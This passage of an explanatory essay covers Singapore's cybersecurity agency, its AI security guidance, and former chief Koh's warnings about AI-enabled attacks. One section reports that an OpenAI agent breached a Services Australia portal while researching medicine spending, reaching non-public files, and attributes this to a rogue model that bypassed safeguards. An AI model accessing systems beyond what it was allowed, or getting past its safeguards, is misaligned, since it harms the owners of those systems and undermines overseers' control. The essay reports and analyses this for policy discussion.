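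There is little evidence in CSA's announcements that the consultation changed much. CSA describes the final text in almost the same words as the draft, with the same method and the same three example uses. On the page for the final text, CSA says it is releasing the Addendum "for public consultation", although the consultation had closed more than five months earlier. CSA thanks contributors but does not list which comments it accepted. The measures remained voluntary, as AmChamSG had hoped, but CSA had proposed that from the start.

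### After an AI agent broke into an Australian government system

On 18 June 2026, the day after CSA released the final Addendum, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The agent was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that it reached public and non-public files on the health data portal, in what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. Australia then told government departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) attributed the breach to a rogue model that had bypassed safeguards during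 training.

If nobody had hijacked the agent, this was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security breach for Services Australia. The Addendum is relevant mainly to organisations in OpenAI's position, which run an agent and can limit its tools, network access and permissions. Services Australia needed ordinary cybersecurity that could withstand unusually persistent attempts to gain access. CSA gives that kind of advice elsewhere, including in Koh's May 2026 letter to CII owners.

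The incident prompted at least three Singaporean MPs to ask how their government assesses and manages the risks of agents. Tan Kiat How, a junior minister in the digital ministry, replied in October that Singapore "cannot wait for others to tell us" (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). The three-month delay in Australia's case supports his point.

Singapore would still like AI developers to tell it when their agents get into someone else's network. On 13 October, Shanmugam said that the AI companies Singapore had approached had generally shown "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). But that is much weaker than a duty to report, and the two-hour reporting rule for CII owners doesn't apply to foreign developers in these cases.

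That same afternoon, CSA held a closed-door discussion on AI-enabled threats and the secure adoption of agents. It organised the discussion with a UK government department and OpenAI, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *AI Security Roundtable* (2026). Involving OpenAI makes sense because it knows the most about the Australian breach, though the public cannot know whether the breach came up.

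In October, CSA held a tabletop exercise on agents with Google. Such an exercise can show whether anyone knows who has the authority to switch an agent off, and what else would stop working if they did. A handbook on AI coding assistants also appeared that month. Coding assistants deserve separate advice because they often need permission to run code and change files. Singapore set up a task force on AI-enabled cyber threats in the same month (CNA, *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

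In November, the annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise included AI threats for the first time. Singapore's defenders faced hundreds of AI agents that could take control of a simulated computer network within hours, according to *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026). They also used AI tools to prepare for attacks on essential services. Their position was roughly that of Services Australia, because the agents belonged to someone else and the defenders could not restrict the agents' permissions.

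## What has Koh himself said about AI?

Koh rarely spoke in public about protecting AI systems, even as his agency published guidance on it. Until the spring of 2026, he mostly mentioned AI as one of several new technologies that people could enjoy only if cyberspace was secure. His most detailed statement on AI was a letter in May 2026, two months before he retired, mainly about attackers who use AI.

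Ministers usually give the opening addresses at SICW, so Teo's remarks there about the draft Addendum are not Koh's. Koh briefed reporters, gave interviews and chaired discussions, but he does not appear to have given a speech mainly about AI at any SICW from 2023 to 2026. He had retired by the 2026 event, and CSA's *Speeches* page lists addresses by ministers that week but none by him.

### Brakes on a fast car

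The foreword to CSA's threat review, *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023* (2024), which went to print in July 2024, contains an early statement on AI that is probably Koh's. The writer uses the first person and mentions describing similar concerns in past issues, which fits the chief executive. He calls AI a new threat that had "turbocharged" phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords and data. He gives only one sentence to the subject of the Guidelines that followed three months later, warning that AI is itself "vulnerable to attacks" and that people understood this even less well. He also saw promise in AI that could read large volumes of logs and pick out odd behaviour, reducing analysts' workload.

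At a media briefing during SICW that October, Koh said that a country that wants to "drive fast" must have "good brakes" (Solano, 2024, *Cybersecurity is an enabler to the benefits of emerging technologies*). CSA published the Guidelines the same week, but Koh was talking about technology in general and what it could do for Southeast Asia. He was arguing against the idea that security holds people back. A driver without brakes has to go slowly, and by the same reasoning a bank that cannot stop an AI agent should give it very little to do.

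The comparison works less well for CSA's own AI guidance. The law requires carmakers to fit brakes, whereas the guidance is voluntary and leaves much of the work to the organisation that runs the system. Koh also called cybersecurity a "team sport", which is closer to what CSA asks. He said companies and citizens, as well as governments, had to take responsibility for their own parts.

### "We don't have all the answers"

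In July 2025 Koh spoke at CSA's tenth-anniversary dinner without mentioning AI. He listed the agency's achievements, including its plan for securing industrial control systems and its security labels for smart devices, but left out the Guidelines, which were then nine months old. The attackers he described were sophisticated groups that write malware for particular devices. AI security appeared in his retirement notice a year later, so the subject seems to have gained importance in between.

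Koh came closest to discussing CSA's AI guidance in an interview at SICW 2025, the week the draft Addendum came out. "The government doesn't move fast, and neither does legislation," he said, according to Techsauce's *Singapore's Cyber Strategy*. CSA therefore publishes early guidance on AI and quantum computing and asks for comments. "We admit that we don't have all the answers," he added.

This is a reasonable way to handle a technology that changes faster than Parliament can pass laws. A mistake in a draft does little harm, and companies that already run AI agents may know better than officials which controls work. But the argument depends on the agency changing its drafts in response to useful comments, and there is little sign that it changed the Addendum much. Koh was also defending how CSA writes its advice rather than the advice itself. CSA makes the case for the lifecycle approach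 in its texts, for instance, but Koh does not seem to have made it in his own words.

In the same interview he was much more cautious about quantum computers, which may one day break today's encryption. He believed there was a "first-mover disadvantage", because an organisation that replaces its encryption too early may pick the wrong standard and have to start again. He advised organisations to find out where they use encryption and to buy equipment that can take new algorithms later. The two positions are compatible, because guidance is easier to revise than a country's encryption. The quantum advice could arguably also help a company about to hand its payments to an AI agent, since that change would be hard to reverse.

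Koh's breakfast interview with reporters on 23 October was mostly about diplomacy. *In divided times, cybersecurity becomes the common language* (Solano, 2025) quoted him on the value of having China, Russia, the United States and the European Union in one room. He chaired a panel that day on the United Nations and cyber co-operation.

### Stability between states

On 9 April 2026 Koh gave a keynote address at GITEX Asia, a technology trade fair. In *Cyber Stability*, Koh (2026) argued that the international order was fraying and that states had to keep cyberspace predictable enough for people to use it with confidence. He was worried about escalation. People were now openly discussing "hack back", or breaking into an attacker's computers in return, and he warned that a single misread signal could set off a conflict. He asked states to keep talking, even to those they disagree with, to share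 information about threats, and to uphold international law and the 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.

Koh mentions AI here only to say that its benefits depend on stability, which repeats the argument about brakes. Yet AI makes his worry about misread signals more serious. During a crisis, a government that found an intrusion like the one at Services Australia could easily blame a rival state.

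### The letter to boards

Six days after the speech, CSA publicly warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a software flaw and work out how to exploit it from months to hours. CSA had no indication of misuse at that point.

CSA's immediate recommendations were mostly ordinary security measures. It advised organisations to patch serious flaws in systems connected to the internet, require more than a password from administrators, disconnect test systems they could not secure, and remove access that staff no longer needed. Over the longer term, CSA wanted them to divide their networks so that an intruder could not move around freely, to patch faster, and to use AI to find their own weaknesses. Baker McKenzie pointed out that none of this advice was binding.

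On 5 May 2026, Koh went further in an open letter to the boards and chief executives of CII owners. He wrote that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" in the past month, Computer Weekly's *CSA* reported that day.

His evidence included Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Koh wrote that it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic had restricted the model to vetted defenders. Singapore's government had no access to it, so Koh was relying on what others had found.

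Independent testing supported this. Computer Weekly noted that Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated break-in at a company, a test set by the UK's AI Security Institute that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI had also rated the cyber capability of GPT-5.5, a widely available model, as "High", one step below "Critical".

Koh told the boards that attackers could now find vulnerabilities faster and more cheaply, and could tailor their deceptions to each victim. They also needed less and less time to exploit a flaw once it became public. He wrote that the assumptions behind owners' controls and response plans "may no longer be valid".

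Suppose a water company installs security updates every 30 days, and attackers usually need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw. The company usually fixes the flaw first. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, they have up to 29 days to use each flaw, even though the company updates as quickly as before. Many organisations are far slower. In its 2024 review, CSA gave the average time to patch a vulnerability as more than 200 days.

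Koh asked each board to commission a formal review of:

- its risk assessments, to see whether they account for AI-enabled attacks on both its IT and the systems that control physical equipment;
- its patching, vulnerability management and incident response, to see whether they are fast enough;
- how well it can see which outside suppliers and products it depends on;
- its own use of AI, particularly where AI tools touch sensitive data, software development or critical systems.

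Management was to take the results to the board or executive committee that oversees risk. Serious gaps required clear plans to fix them, explicit decisions about which risks to accept and, if necessary, an immediate change in security spending. CSA said it would follow up with the lead agencies for each sector in the coming weeks.

Only the last item is mainly about securing an organisation's own AI, the subject of the Guidelines and the Addendum. The others are mostly about defending against attackers who use AI, a topic CSA had left out of the Guidelines.

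Koh addressed boards because he thought they should attend to the problem themselves rather than leave it to IT departments. This makes sense because faster patching is partly a business decision. A security manager at a power company can recommend an urgent update to a control system, but usually cannot decide to shut the system down for it or find the money for a spare. The board can do both, and it should also decide whether to accept any residual risk, because it will have to answer for the consequences.

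The letter seems to have been a request, not a written direction under the Cybersecurity Act. But it came from the official who could issue such a direction, and a board that ignored it would find its decision hard to explain after a breach.

### Tan's "continuum"

Tan Kiat How told Parliament the same day that the advances in Mythos were "part of a continuum rather than a step change". He said GPT-5.5 already had comparable abilities and open-source models were likely to catch up within months. In the reply, which his ministry published as MDDI (2026), he also said AI-enabled attacks worsen an existing risk to the financial system rather than create a new kind of risk.

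Tan was mostly describing what the models can do, while Koh's letter was mostly about the effect on defences, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Steady progress in the models can still leave defenders suddenly exposed. The water company is no worse off if attackers speed up from 60 days to 40, but it is exposed once they need less than 30.

Tan's view arguably gives boards more reason to hurry. If Mythos were an isolated leap, Anthropic could contain much of the danger by restricting that one model, but it has no control over open-source models that catch up a few months later.

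Koh and Tan differed in tone, though. Koh dated the shift to the past month, whereas a board that heard only Tan's phrase might have waited for its next annual risk assessment. Tan may have wanted to avoid alarming people about their banks. But he announced Koh's letter in the same reply and, like Koh, said that boards and chief executives had to deal with the problem.

His practical advice was also close to Koh's. He told organisations to update their risk assessments, identify their systems, patch faster, monitor continuously and govern their own use of AI, for which he recommended the Addendum. He also urged them to use AI to defend their systems. The government was already piloting such tools and building some of its own to avoid depending on any single outside party. CSA was reviewing the obligations of CII owners to account for faster attacks, so some of what Koh had asked for could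 later become compulsory.

Tan said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an entire attack campaign, but that this was "a matter of time". The break-in at Services Australia came six weeks later. It was a single intrusion that apparently nobody had ordered, so it was not quite what Tan had predicted, but it does suggest that Koh was right to ask for a prompt review.

### After Koh's retirement

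Koh gave CNA his first exclusive media interview since retiring, published on 27 July 2026. The view in its headline, *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before* (2026), is much the same as the one in his letter. He had already taken this position in May, while he was still Commissioner, so his commercial interest through Ensign InfoSecurity doesn't explain it.

Koh's emphasis had changed a good deal since 2024. He had earlier presented security as enabling people to enjoy new technology, including AI, but now he presented AI as the reason their existing security might fail. CSA continued its earlier work on protecting AI systems and released the final Addendum six weeks after the letter.

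When Koh left, the agency was already planning to review the national cybersecurity strategy because of AI-enabled threats, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Shanmugam launched the new strategy at SICW on 13 October. Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware* that he said Singapore would act "at the speed of the threat", which continues Koh's argument about speed. The strategy also covers critical infrastructure and international partnerships, both long-standing concerns of Koh's.

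The strategy differs more from Koh's position on who should protect users. Koh had stressed that every organisation and citizen must do their part. The strategy keeps that idea but adds a national service, due in 2027, that will stop users in Singapore from reaching known phishing and malware sites. CSA will run it under the Online Criminal Harms Act, with checks before it blocks a site and a right of appeal afterwards. Chee reported that the number of infected systems detected in Singapore had risen from 117,300 in 2024 to 284,300 in 2025, which helps to explain why the government did not want to rely on users' caution alone.

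The service will protect people who have never read CSA's advice. But it can block only sites that someone has already identified, and attackers can use AI to set up new ones quickly. It would also do little for a power company whose software has an undiscovered flaw. The service continues some of the work from Koh's time in office, since a government task force recommended such a service in 2022.

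The October plans for quantum computing are firmer than Koh's advice of a year earlier. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore now wants CII systems to finish moving to quantum-safe encryption by 2031, and encourages other exposed organisations to do so by 2035. Those dates give organisations less time to wait in the hope of avoiding the "first-mover disadvantage".

Singapore intends to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Cyber strategy*, reported that the aim is to hunt for threats and fix weaknesses before attackers strike. This develops an idea from the 2024 foreword, in which AI would help analysts read their logs. However, the best models may not be available to Singapore. It had no access to Mythos in May, and Tan said the government did not assume it would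 always get early access to frontier models. The plan's success will therefore depend partly on which customers foreign AI companies choose to supply first.
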